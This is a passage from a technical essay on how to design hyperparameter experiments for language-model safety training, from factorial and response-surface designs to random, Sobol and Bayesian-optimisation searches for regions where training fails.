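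The resolution of a design, written as a Roman numeral, indicates how serious the aliasing is:

- At resolution III, main effects are aliased with interactions between pairs.
- At resolution IV, main effects are clear of these interactions, but the interactions are aliased with one another.
- At resolution V, main effects and pairwise interactions are all separable, provided that interactions of three or more hyperparameters are negligible.

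A two-level design of resolution V can test five hyperparameters in only 16 runs. The lab sets the fifth hyperparameter's coded level (−1 or +1) to the product of the other four, which aliases each pairwise interaction only with the three-way interaction of the remaining hyperparameters.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used this design to study five on-off choices in training small language models. It trained 16 configurations with two seeds each, for 32 runs in total, and measured final validation loss. The configurations were the five with one choice switched on, the ten with three, and the one with all five, so they did not include the baseline with everything off. A lab that wants to test its usual recipe too can run the other half of the factorial, which contains that baseline, all ten pairs of changes, and the five sets of four. That half is the natural choice for a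 lab worried about a repeat of the GPT-4o update, because it tests every pair of changes directly.

### Screening a long list

Alignment recipes have many more than five hyperparameters, and a lab may suspect that only a few of them matter. In that case, the first step is a screening experiment to find those few. Resolution III designs can screen seven variables in eight runs, or 15 variables in 16 runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises in its statistics handbook that the first experiment should be a screening design whenever there are many factors, even if the eventual goal is a detailed map.

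Screening works because a fractional design becomes a fuller one when some of its variables prove irrelevant. Box and Hunter describe a design with 16 variables in 32 runs. If only three of the variables affect the response, the 32 runs contain a complete factorial in those three, whichever they are, with every combination run four times.

In a resolution III design, an aliased interaction of opposite sign can cancel a main effect, and the lab may then drop a hyperparameter that matters. NIST's remedy is a foldover, which repeats the design with every high and low setting swapped. This turns an eight-run design for seven hyperparameters into a 16-run design in which no main effect is aliased with a pairwise interaction.

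Testing only two levels can also lead researchers to drop a variable wrongly because its effect is curved. If the unsafe-answer rate is lowest at a middling KL coefficient and equally high at the two levels tested, the experiment shows no main effect. Adding runs at the centre of the design helps catch this. If their average differs from the average at the corners, at least one hyperparameter has a curved effect, though the comparison doesn't show which.

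### Moving towards a better region

Box and Wilson (1951), in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, turned these designs into a method for finding good operating conditions, which became known as response-surface methodology. They were a statistician and a chemist working on chemical processes. Their starting point was that any smooth surface looks flat over a small enough area. A lab can therefore run a small factorial around its current recipe and fit a plane,

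$$\hat y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

The plane rises fastest in the direction $(b_1, \dots, b_k)$. The lab makes further runs along that line, called the path of steepest ascent, until the response stops improving. It then runs another small factorial there to find a new direction. If the response should be low, such as an unsafe-answer rate, the lab moves in the opposite direction.

NIST's *Single response* works through an example with a chemical yield that depends on temperature and reaction time. Four corner runs and five centre runs give

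$$\hat y = 40.64 - 1.29x_1 + 11.14x_2$$

where one unit of $x_1$ is 30 °C and one unit of $x_2$ is 50 minutes. The path therefore lengthens the reaction by about 50 minutes for every 3.5 °C by which it lowers the temperature. A lab could do the same with the logarithms of the learning rate and the KL coefficient. The direction depends on the chosen units, so two teams that scale the learning rate differently will follow different paths from the same results.

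*Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II* (Box, 1999) illustrates how quickly this can improve results. In a teaching example with paper helicopters, one fractional design and one path of steepest ascent raised the flight time from 2.23 to 3.47 seconds in a total of 21 runs.

### The second-order model

Near an optimum the plane stops being useful, because the surface bends. The standard next step is a second-order model, which adds squares and pairwise products:

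$$\hat y = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i x_i + \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_{ii} x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} x_i x_j$$

A full quadratic model of five hyperparameters has 21 coefficients, made up of one constant, five linear terms, five squares and ten products. Estimating them requires at least 21 runs and at least three levels of each hyperparameter. NIST's *Response surface designs* notes that a full three-level factorial would take $3^5 = 243$ runs.

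The central composite design needs far fewer. For five hyperparameters it consists of:

- 16 corner runs, which are the resolution V half of the two-level factorial and estimate the linear terms and products;
- ten axial runs, two per hyperparameter, which move that hyperparameter up or down from the centre and leave the others there, and so make it possible to estimate the squares;
- six runs at the centre, which measure how much repeated runs differ by chance.

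NIST's *What are small composite designs?* gives the same total, 32 runs, as typical for five factors. The lab can run the corners first and add the axial runs only if it finds curvature. The centre runs must use different seeds, or they will understate the chance variation.

The lab also has to choose how far from the centre to put the axial runs. If the corners lie at $\pm 1$ and the axial runs are at a distance of $16^{1/4} = 2$, the design is rotatable, meaning that the fitted surface is equally precise in every direction from the centre. If the lab can't go beyond the range of the corners, it can put the axial runs at $\pm 1$, on the faces of the cube. This face-centred design estimates the squared terms less precisely. The lab can instead shrink the whole design until the axial runs fit inside the range, which gives the inscribed design.

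Box–Behnken designs place runs at the centre of the cube and at the midpoints of its edges (or the corresponding points in more dimensions), so they never set all the hyperparameters to extreme values at once. Penn State's *Box-Behnken Designs* recommends them where extreme combinations should be avoided. In alignment training, combining the highest learning rate with the weakest KL penalty and the most epochs may well produce a broken model that contributes little to the fit, although a lab looking for failures would still want that run.

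| Design for five hyperparameters | Runs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the two-level factorial | 8 | Main effects, if interactions are negligible |
| Half of the two-level factorial | 16 | Main effects and pairwise interactions |
| Central composite | 32 | The full second-order model |
| Box–Behnken | 46 | The full second-order model |
| Three-level factorial | 243 | The second-order model and many higher terms |

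*Optimization of Actuarial Neural Networks with Response Surface Methodology* (2024) used a central composite design to tune the hyperparameters of neural networks for insurance work.

### Reading the fitted surface

With two or three important hyperparameters, a contour plot is the simplest way to read the fitted model. An alignment lab measures several responses, and it can fit a surface for each from the same 32 runs. It can then draw the line where the predicted unsafe-answer rate equals its limit and add the corresponding lines for over-refusal and capability. The area that satisfies all three limits is the model's estimate of the good region.

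With more hyperparameters, the lab can use algebra instead. If $b$ is the vector of linear coefficients and $B$ the symmetric matrix with $b_{ii}$ on its diagonal and $b_{ij}/2$ elsewhere, the surface is level at

$$x_s = -\tfrac{1}{2} B^{-1} b$$

The eigenvalues of $B$ describe how the surface curves around that point. The point is a peak if all the eigenvalues are negative, a valley floor if all are positive, and a saddle if the signs are mixed, with the response rising in some directions and falling in others. An eigenvalue near zero indicates a ridge, a direction in which the response hardly changes. Box values ridges because an experimenter can move along one to improve something else. For example, a lab that finds a ridge of equally safe configurations can choose the one with the least over-refusal.

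### Can a quadratic deal with a cliff?

The main objection to this approach is that a second-order surface is smooth and has at most one peak or valley. If safety collapses abruptly at some learning rate, the fitted surface will show a gentle slope there. If an otherwise safe region contains an isolated pocket of failures, no term in the fitted equation can represent it.

Box made the same objection himself. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development* (Box, 1991), which first appeared more than thirty years earlier, he proposes a game in which the reader picks a design and he, as devil's advocate, picks the surface. He chooses a surface with large interactions against one-at-a-time experiments, one with large three-way interactions against fractional factorials, an exponential response against a second-order fit, and "a flat plane with a single point sticking out from the surface"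 against a grid.

His answer is that no single design has to succeed. The experimenter starts with a simple model over a small area, arranges the runs to reveal when the model is inadequate, and then extends the design, moves it or transforms the variables. He had learned this at the British chemical company ICI, where engineers told him that they had tried statistical design and it hadn't worked. They had planned huge factorials covering every factor over its whole range, and abandoned them when the first few results showed that they should be using much higher temperatures and pressures. Fitting a quadratic across a lab's full range of learning rates would repeat their mistake. Fitting one around a recipe that already works is much more reliable, though experimenters still need to measure how closely real surfaces resemble a quadratic there.

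A lack-of-fit test checks whether the fitted model has the wrong shape. Repeated runs at the centre show how much results vary by chance, and the test rejects the model if the other results miss the fitted surface by much more than that. The 32-run design has 27 distinct configurations and the model has 21 coefficients, which leaves six degrees of freedom for lack of fit and five for chance variation. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects the model only if the mean square for lack of fit is at least about five times the variance among the repeated runs.

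That standard is hard to meet when runs are noisy, as NIST's chemical example shows. The hotter run yielded 8.7 points less than the cooler one at the shorter reaction time, but 3.6 points more at the longer time. This could be an important interaction, but the five identical centre runs ranged from 29.7 to 48.3, so the test found no significant lack of fit and the path of steepest ascent leaves it out. Box and Wilson recommended their methods for fields "where experimentation is sequential and the error fairly small". Safety training may not meet either condition well, because each run often takes days and the results vary with the seed.

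The quadratic model did better in recent simulations than the objection would lead one to expect. In *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025) generated artificial surfaces, some second-order and others much steeper sixth-order polynomials. They sampled each surface with several designs, fitted several models, and measured the prediction error at 1,000 new points. On the sixth-order surfaces, with six factors and 52 runs, either the full second-order model or a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted best, depending on the design. They conclude that the full second-order model is a robust choice for prediction whatever the true surface. With only three factors and 16 runs, errors on the sixth-order surfaces were more than twice as large for all the methods.

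This supports using the model to predict typical responses from few runs. It is weaker evidence about safety limits, because even a steep sixth-order polynomial is smooth, and an error averaged over 1,000 points can be small while the model misses a narrow region. Among designs confined to the original range, one that spreads its runs evenly through the space performed best on these surfaces.

### The 64-run example

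The 32-run central composite design would use half of the invented lab's budget. Suppose the lab chooses the face-centred version, in which every hyperparameter is set to 0, 0.5 or 1. The end values again contribute nothing, so a run falls in pocket A only if both bands contain 0.5, which happens with probability $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$. The design therefore misses pocket A in about 94% of placements and pocket B in about 98%. A Box–Behnken design uses the same three levels and does no better.

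The inscribed version does much better with the same number of runs. Its axial runs lie at 0 and 1, and its corners at 0.25 and 0.75. A band contains one of the two corner values with probability 0.5, and the 16 corners include every combination of these values for any two hyperparameters. The chance of hitting pocket A is

$$0.5^2 + 0.25^2 \approx 0.31$$

where the second term again comes from runs with both hyperparameters at 0.5. That nearly equals the 33% for the 64-run grid when the lab doesn't know which hyperparameters matter. For pocket B the chance is about 14%, compared with the grid's 17%.

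Even when a design finds the pocket, the fitted model can greatly overestimate its size. In the lucky 6% of cases, all six centre runs of the face-centred design fail, along with six of the axial runs. With a failure scored as 1 and a pass as 0, the second-order model fitted to these results explains about 97% of their variation. But with the other three hyperparameters at their central values, it predicts more than 0.5 over about 38% of the square formed by the two that matter, while the pocket covers only 4%. The lack-of-fit test would detect this error, because the six centre runs agree perfectly and all lie above the fitted surface. The lab could then put its other 32 runs around the centre to find the pocket's edges.

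In the other 94% of placements there is nothing to test. If the runs also miss pocket B, all 32 pass, the fitted surface is flat, and neither the lack-of-fit test nor the contour plot shows where to put the remaining 32. If the unsafe-answer rate began to rise some way outside the pocket, nearby runs could detect the slope and the sequential method could follow it.

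## Random and evenly spread sampling

In random search, a lab sets a range for each hyperparameter, draws each value independently and at random from its range, and trains the resulting configurations. With 64 runs, random search finds the pockets in the invented example more often than any of the designs discussed so far.

### Why a grid repeats itself

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, gave the main argument for random sampling. Suppose a response depends strongly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the KL coefficient. A nine-run grid with three values of each hyperparameter tests only three learning rates, three times each, whereas nine random draws test nine. The lab doesn't need to know in advance which hyperparameter matters, because random draws give each one nine different values.

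A response surface like this has a low effective dimension, meaning that it depends on many hyperparameters but behaves almost like a function of a few. If only $m$ of $k$ hyperparameters matter, a grid with $L$ levels of each uses $L^k$ runs to test only $L^m$ meaningfully different combinations. For example, the 108-run safety grid of Li and colleagues included only six learning rates, with 18 runs at each.

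The argument is weaker when the response depends on a combination of hyperparameters. If only the ratio of the learning rate to $\beta$ mattered, a four-by-four grid with equal logarithmic steps would test seven different ratios, not four. Bergstra and Bengio accept that a grid can come close to random search when the important direction runs at an angle to the grid's axes.

### The comparison with grid search

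Bergstra and Bengio tested their argument against an earlier study by Larochelle and colleagues, who had tuned small neural networks on image-classification tasks with grids of about 100 runs on average. For each of eight data sets, Bergstra and Bengio drew 256 random configurations from roughly the same ranges. They split the results into small groups, treated each group as a separate search, and recorded the best model in each. Random searches of eight runs over the same seven hyperparameters as the grids matched or beat the grids.

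They also tried a larger space that included several ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful. Random search needed 32 runs to beat the grids consistently in this space, and with 64 or more it found better models than it had in the smaller space.

To explain these results, they fitted a surrogate model that estimates how sensitive the response is to each hyperparameter. Only one to four hyperparameters mattered on each data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the others changed from one data set to the next, so nobody could have known beforehand which hyperparameters to include in a small grid.

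Random search did less well when compared with tuning by skilled people. Larochelle and colleagues had tuned deep belief networks, an older type of model with up to 32 hyperparameters, by combining grid search with their own judgement. They used 41 runs on average. A random search of 128 runs found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three.

These were small networks, and the aim was to find the most accurate one. Newer evidence on effective dimension comes from language models. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, define the effective number of hyperparameters as the number of directions in which the loss curves around its optimum, and estimate it from the best results of a random search. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that this number shrinks as models grow, eventually to one. That is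 encouraging for a lab that wants the best configuration, but it is weak evidence about safety failures, because a hyperparameter that has no effect near the optimum may still matter a great deal elsewhere.

### The chance of missing a region

Random search also comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on effective dimension. Suppose a failure region has share $p$, meaning that a single draw lands in it with probability $p$. The draw misses it with probability $1-p$. Since the draws are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them miss is

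$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

This formula doesn't depend on the region's shape or the number of hyperparameters. A region in several separate pieces is as easy to hit as a single block with the same total share.

In the invented example, pocket A has $p = 0.04$ and pocket B has $p = 0.008$. With 64 draws,

$$0.96^{64} \approx 0.07, \qquad 0.992^{64} \approx 0.60$$

so the lab misses pocket A about 7% of the time and pocket B about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, it needs

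$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

draws, which comes to 74 for pocket A and 373 for pocket B. Whether the extra runs are worth their cost depends on how much harm a missed failure would do.

The table compares the earlier designs with the same number of random draws.

| Design | Runs | Hits A | Hits B | Random draws hit A | Random draws hit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 21 | 44% | 16% | 58% | 16% |
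| Inscribed central composite | 32 | 31% | 14% | 73% | 23% |
| Grid over three hyperparameters, centred levels | 64 | 33% | 17% | 93% | 40% |

The figures for the planned designs are averages over all the places where the pockets might be. For any one placement, a fixed grid either hits a pocket or misses it, and repeating the grid won't change that. The figures for random draws hold wherever the pockets are, because the draws are random.

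However, the results of random search are harder to interpret. The grid's four failed runs in pocket A showed which pair of hyperparameters was responsible. Random search hits the pocket 2.6 times on average. If three runs fail, their values will be close together on the two relevant hyperparameters, but there is a 28% chance that they will also fall within a band of 0.2 on at least one of the other three. In that case, the lab would need a few more runs to tell which ones matter.

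### Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling

Independent random draws form clumps and leave gaps. The review *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that random search with any fixed number of runs may miss large parts of the space. Space-filling designs spread the runs more evenly and still test many values of each hyperparameter.

The simplest evenly spread design is the Latin hypercube, which McKay, Beckman and Conover first described in 1979 (*A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, 2000). For 64 runs, the lab divides each hyperparameter's range into 64 equal intervals and draws one value from each. It then shuffles each hyperparameter's values separately and combines them into 64 configurations. The runs therefore cover the whole range of whichever hyperparameter turns out to matter.

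McKay and colleagues proved that if the response only rises or only falls as each input increases, a Latin hypercube estimates its average at least as precisely as random draws do. They tried this on a four-input simulation of a burst water pipe, repeating a 16-run design 50 times. The estimated average pressure varied about a quarter as much across the repeats as it did with random draws.

A Latin hypercube spreads runs evenly only along single axes. *SF-SFD* (2023) warns that it guarantees nothing about combinations of variables and may therefore miss interactions. In the invented example, a 64-run Latin hypercube nearly always puts 12 to 14 runs in each of pocket A's two bands, but whether any run lies in both depends on the shuffling. It misses pocket A about 4% of the time, compared with 7% for random draws. For pocket B, which depends on three hyperparameters, the miss rates are 58%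 and 60%, so the Latin hypercube has almost no advantage.

Sobol sequences also spread the runs over combinations. They are low-discrepancy sequences, meaning that the share of points in any box stays close to the box's share of the space. Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017) write in *Critical Hyper-Parameters* that if each of $d$ axes is split in half, each resulting cell contains exactly one of $2^d$ Sobol points. With five hyperparameters, 32 runs therefore cover every combination of low and high halves, much as a full two-level factorial does, but without repeating any value.

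*On dropping the first Sobol' point* (2020) explains that this balance holds for blocks of points whose sizes are powers of two. A lab with enough compute for 60 runs would do better to find compute for four more than to cut a 64-point design to 60.

An unmodified Sobol sequence is the same every time, so every repetition would miss a failure region that lies between its points. Scrambling solves this by randomly permuting the digits of the coordinates. According to *Coarse scrambling for Sobol' and Niederreiter sequences* (2025), scrambling aims to keep the even spread while making each point, taken alone, uniformly distributed. The expected number of hits on any region is then the same as for random draws, but the formula $(1-p)^n$ no longer applies because the points aren't independent.

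Researchers already use these designs to map hyperparameters. *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (2023) used scrambled Sobol points to sample hyperparameters for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) varied two reinforcement learning hyperparameters across 64 Sobol points and ran five seeds at each point, for a total of 320 runs per algorithm. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open-weights coding model, used Sobol sequences to search for batch sizes and learning rates at several model scales.

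### Where the gain fades

Spreading points evenly usually helps, but the gain is often small. Bergstra and Bengio simulated a search for a randomly placed target that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. Sobol sequences found the target a few percentage points more often than random draws did, mostly in experiments of 100 to 300 runs. Latin hypercubes did no better than random draws. Some grids were best at finding cube-shaped targets, but every grid did worse than the other methods when the target was a long, thin box.

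Bousquet and colleagues found larger gains in real training runs. They mainly tested a scrambled and randomly shifted Hammersley sequence, which is related to Sobol's. On artificial language tasks with five hyperparameters, 50 runs using this sequence did as well as about 81 random runs. The advantage was less clear on a standard language-modelling dataset with seven hyperparameters. There, the sequence beat random search in 22 of 36 comparisons at 20 runs each, which could be chance, and in only half of them at 30 runs. For fewer than about ten runs, they prefer Latin hypercubes.

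They call Sobol sequences risky, after unconvincing results in a test with 20 runs. But Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2015), in *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces*, compared methods for computing averages of known functions and found that Sobol points generally did best. Latin hypercubes beat them only for some functions and small samples. The number of runs may explain part of the disagreement. *SF-SFD* notes that Sobol points can do much worse when there are few of them for the number of dimensions, or when their number isn't a power of two, as in the 20-run test.

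There is also a limit that no arrangement can get around. *Perfect vector sets, properly overlapping partitions, and largest empty box* (2016) gives a lower bound on the largest empty box that $n$ points leave in $d$ dimensions:

$$\text{volume} \ge \frac{\log_2 d}{4(n + \log_2 d)}$$

For 64 runs and five hyperparameters, this is about 0.9% of the space, slightly more than pocket B occupies. No placement of 64 runs is certain to hit every box-shaped failure region of that size.

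A lab with 64 runs still has little reason to avoid a scrambled sequence, since it adds no expense and software for it is easy to find. Plain random draws are more convenient when the number of runs is uncertain. Bergstra and Bengio point out that the lab can stop a random search at any time, add runs when more computers become free, and ignore a crashed run. Losing a point does more damage to an evenly spread design.

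### Choosing the ranges and scales

The share $p$ is not a fixed property of a failure region. It depends on the ranges and scales from which the lab draws. For a positive hyperparameter such as the learning rate, the usual choice is a logarithmic scale. The lab draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

$$x = a\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{u}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the range. With a range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, half the draws fall below $10^{-5}$. If the lab drew the learning rate itself uniformly, only 9% would.

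This choice can determine whether the search succeeds. Suppose one of pocket A's bands covers the lowest fifth of the logarithmic scale, from $10^{-6}$ to about $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. On the uniform scale, that band contains only 1.5% of the draws, so the pocket's share of the draws falls from 4% to 0.3%, and the chance that 64 draws all miss it rises from 7% to 82%. If the band covers the highest fifth instead, the uniform scale makes a miss almost impossible. A lab that worries mainly about high learning rates could draw more of them.

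Lourie and colleagues recommend starting with a logarithmic scale for positive hyperparameters, a linear scale for those that can take any real value, and a logit scale for those with an upper and a lower bound. The logit of $x$ is $\ln(x/(1-x))$, which stretches the values near 0 and 1. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% safety data is as large as the step from 98% to 99%. If a hyperparameter has only a few possible values, they suggest giving each value the same number of runs.

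A logarithmic scale leaves out zero, such as no KL penalty, but random draws can also include it. Bergstra and Bengio set the penalty on large weights to zero in half the draws and drew it from a logarithmic scale in the other half.

Wider ranges make every pocket harder to find. If the lab doubles the width of all five ranges and the pockets' bands stay the same, pocket A's share falls to 1% and the miss rate for 64 draws rises to 53%. Narrower ranges make the pockets inside them easier to find, but any failure outside them has $p = 0$, so no number of runs will find it. The ranges should therefore cover every setting that somebody at the lab might plausibly use, including those that nobody expects to work well.

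### The objection that random search doesn't learn

Random search chooses each configuration without using earlier results. Even if every run with a high learning rate has produced a broken model, it keeps drawing high learning rates. This wastes compute for a lab that wants the single best configuration. Mahadik and colleagues simulated searches for good DPO settings, using statistical models fitted to their own runs. Several adaptive methods found better settings than random search with the larger of two budgets. No method did detectably better than random search with the smaller budget, equal to about two full runs, because it usually ran out before the adaptive methods could use any results.

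The *Quasi-random search* chapter of Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook recommends evenly spread sampling while a team is still exploring, and adaptive methods once it wants to settle on a final configuration. The chapter reports that, in its developers' experience, an adaptive method rarely beats an evenly spread search with twice as many runs, especially when most runs happen in parallel and there are few earlier results to learn from.

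The better reply to the objection is that a lab can use runs chosen without regard to their results to answer questions it hadn't thought of before training. Google's guide notes that a team can change its objective afterwards without repeating any runs. The best settings can differ between objectives. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate for their 4-billion-parameter model was $4 \times 10^{-7}$ on chat benchmarks and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ on tests of knowledge and reasoning. An adaptive search for the best chat score would probably have left few runs near the second value.

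Random draws also give an unbiased estimate of the share of the space where runs fail. If 3 of 64 runs fail, the estimate is 4.7%, though its standard error is 2.6 percentage points. The same calculation on an adaptive search would mostly reflect where the search sampled. A search for safe configurations avoids regions that fail, so the calculation would underestimate their share.

Bergstra and Bengio suggest combining random draws with a controlled comparison to measure the effect of one hyperparameter. For example, a lab could choose four shares of safety data, draw 16 random combinations of the other four hyperparameters, and train a model with each combination at each share, which also takes 64 runs. The lab would learn whether more safety data helps across many recipes or only near the usual one, but it would test only 16 combinations of the other hyperparameters.

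Saved models from random draws are especially useful when a lab discovers a new kind of failure, because the miss formula applies to that failure too. Suppose the lab later tests the models from 64 random draws for sycophancy and finds it in none of them. It can then say with 95% confidence that sycophancy affects less than 4.6% of the space, since $(1 - 0.046)^{64} \approx 0.05$. That percentage applies to the ranges and scales the lab drew from. Most of its real training will happen close to its usual recipe, where failures may be more or less common.

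## Bayesian optimisation and other adaptive search

Adaptive search uses the results of finished runs to choose the next one. If ten runs have shown that high learning rates ruin the model, the eleventh can use a lower one. When one run takes days on many GPUs, a lab can spare a few minutes of computing to choose its settings. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* for choosing mixtures of training data. They reason that because each result takes so much computing, every choice should draw on all the results so far.

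The best-known adaptive method is Bayesian optimisation, which repeats a short loop:

1. The lab trains a small first set of configurations, usually an evenly spread one such as a Sobol design.
2. It fits a surrogate model to the results. For every untried configuration, the surrogate gives a predicted response and the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. It computes an acquisition function, a score for how much a run at each configuration is likely to help, and picks the configuration with the highest score. This needs no training, only the surrogate.
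4. It trains that configuration, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

When the budget runs out, Chen and colleagues choose the configuration with the best predicted average rather than the one with the best single result. This gives some protection against choosing a configuration that did well only because of a lucky seed.

### How the surrogate makes predictions

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the responses at any set of configurations as jointly normally distributed, and it assumes that nearby configurations have similar responses. A function called the kernel sets how similar. A common choice is the squared exponential,

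$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the uncertainty about a response before any runs, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Software usually chooses both to fit the finished runs. If those runs gave results $\mathbf{y}$, the prediction at $x$ has mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1}), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}$$

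where $m$ is the average expected beforehand, $\mathbf{k}$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each finished run, $K$ holds those between the finished runs, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance from chance.

Suppose a lab expects an over-refusal rate of 14%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and its first run gives 10%. Ignoring chance variation, the formulas give a prediction of 10.5% half a length scale from that run, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Two length scales away, the prediction is 13.5% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, almost the same as before the run.

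The lab can also fit a separate length scale for each hyperparameter. A short length scale means the response changes quickly along that axis, so the fitted values show which hyperparameters matter. Chen and colleagues used this method to see which of 17 training datasets influenced each benchmark. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depended strongly on the mathematics datasets.

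### Choosing between a safe guess and an uncertain one

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. For a response that should be low, let $y^*$ be the lowest value so far. A new run improves on it by $y^* - y(x)$ if that is positive and by nothing otherwise. The average improvement is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (y^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

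where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the lowest over-refusal rate so far is 10%. A configuration close to the best run has a prediction of $9.8 \pm 0.3$%, and one in a little-explored area has $11 \pm 2$%. For the nearby configuration, $z = 0.67$ and

$$\mathrm{EI} = 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.32 \approx 0.25$$

For the distant one, $z = -0.5$ and

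$$\mathrm{EI} = -1 \times 0.31 + 2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.40$$

The nearby configuration has a 75% chance of beating the record and the distant one only 31%, but the distant one could beat it by several points, so the lab trains that one first. If the result is 15%, the uncertainty in that area shrinks, and the lab will probably train the nearby configuration next.

Another rule, used when the response should be low, picks the point with the smallest value of $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, where a larger $\kappa$ favours uncertain areas. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Hutter and colleagues, 2016) reports that a rule of this kind gave results similar to those from expected improvement.

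### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, proposed the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a surrogate that models which configurations tend to give good responses rather than predicting the response from the configuration. TPE splits the finished runs into a small group with the best results and a larger group with the rest, and estimates how densely each group covers the space. It then places the next run where the density of good runs is highest relative to the density of the others. For example, a range of learning rates that contains 30% of the good runs and 10% of the rest has a ratio of 3. Expected improvement rises with this ratio, so both kinds of surrogate can be used to maximise expected improvement.

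The tree structure handles hyperparameters that matter only when another hyperparameter takes certain values. A lab that wants to include runs without a KL penalty can make the penalty an on-off choice and search over its coefficient only when the penalty is on. The original version, as Wang and colleagues note, uses a separate one-dimensional density estimate for each hyperparameter, so it can easily overlook interactions between them.

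### Safety limits, several responses and parallel runs

Minimising over-refusal alone would lead the search towards models that comply with everything. A lab can prevent this by fitting a separate surrogate to each safety response and treating the limits as constraints. A common rule, which Jacob Gardner and colleagues set out in 2014, multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the configuration meets every limit:

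$$\mathrm{EI}_c(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x) \prod_j P\big(f_j(x) \le L_j\big)$$

Only runs that meet the limits count towards the record $y^*$. In the example above, suppose the nearby configuration has a 90% chance of meeting the limit on unsafe answers and the distant one 40%. Their scores become 0.22 and 0.16, so the lab now trains the nearby one.

Averaging all the responses into a single score is simpler but riskier. In Chen and colleagues' tests of 7-billion-parameter models, the data mixture with the best average over all benchmarks ranked last on HumanEval, a coding test. They suggest that researchers who care particularly about safety evaluations may need a more robust measure than the average.

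A lab that hasn't decided how much over-refusal it would accept for fewer unsafe answers can search for the Pareto front instead. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration is at least as good on every response and better on at least one. With two responses, the lab can measure the search's progress by the area that the tested configurations dominate, relative to a fixed reference point. With more responses, this area becomes a volume, called the hypervolume. The acquisition function is then the expected increase in that area or hypervolume from testing a new configuration.

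Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, tested this on merging, which combines the weights of finished models without further training. They searched for good trade-offs between instruction following, mathematics and coding in merges of 4-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On held-out questions, Bayesian optimisation had a larger average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons. Random search did slightly better in the other, a merge with a single mixing weight. Bayesian optimisation's largest advantage was in a three-model Llama merge with six hyperparameters, where its hypervolume was almost eight times that of random search. Random search had 100 evaluations and Bayesian optimisation had 4 to 18 more, which is too few to explain a gap of this size.

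Choosing runs one at a time can take too long. If a run takes two days, 64 runs in sequence take 128 days, while eight batches of eight parallel runs take 16. The eight configurations with the highest scores would often be near-copies of one another, so batch rules either evaluate the expected benefit of the whole batch or lower the scores around configurations already in it. Larger batches shorten the search, but more of the choices are then based on out-of-date results.

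### Uses in post-training

Chen and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation to the data mixture for supervised fine-tuning. They used the Tulu 3 data, whose 17 datasets include some safety data, and trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on up to 256 mixtures. The 460 runs took 13,119 GPU-hours. Their search reached the best mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model with a speed-up of 195% over RegMix, an earlier method that fits a linear model to randomly chosen mixtures. They published the results of all the runs, so other researchers can test a search method by looking results up instead of training models.

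Researchers also use Bayesian optimisation for reinforcement learning. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tunes the weights that spread a reward over the tokens of an answer. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the search a total time budget, because some trials can take longer than others.

There is less evidence on safety responses, and some of it concerns settings outside training. *SafeTune* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to trade off harmfulness against relevance, but it tunes the system prompt and generation settings of a finished model. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) tunes system prompts and content filters using Optuna, a popular package for hyperparameter search. In 24 trials, Optuna found settings about as good as the best in a full grid of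 48. This result is modest, because 24 settings drawn at random from the grid would include at least one of its three best 88% of the time.

### The evidence against random search

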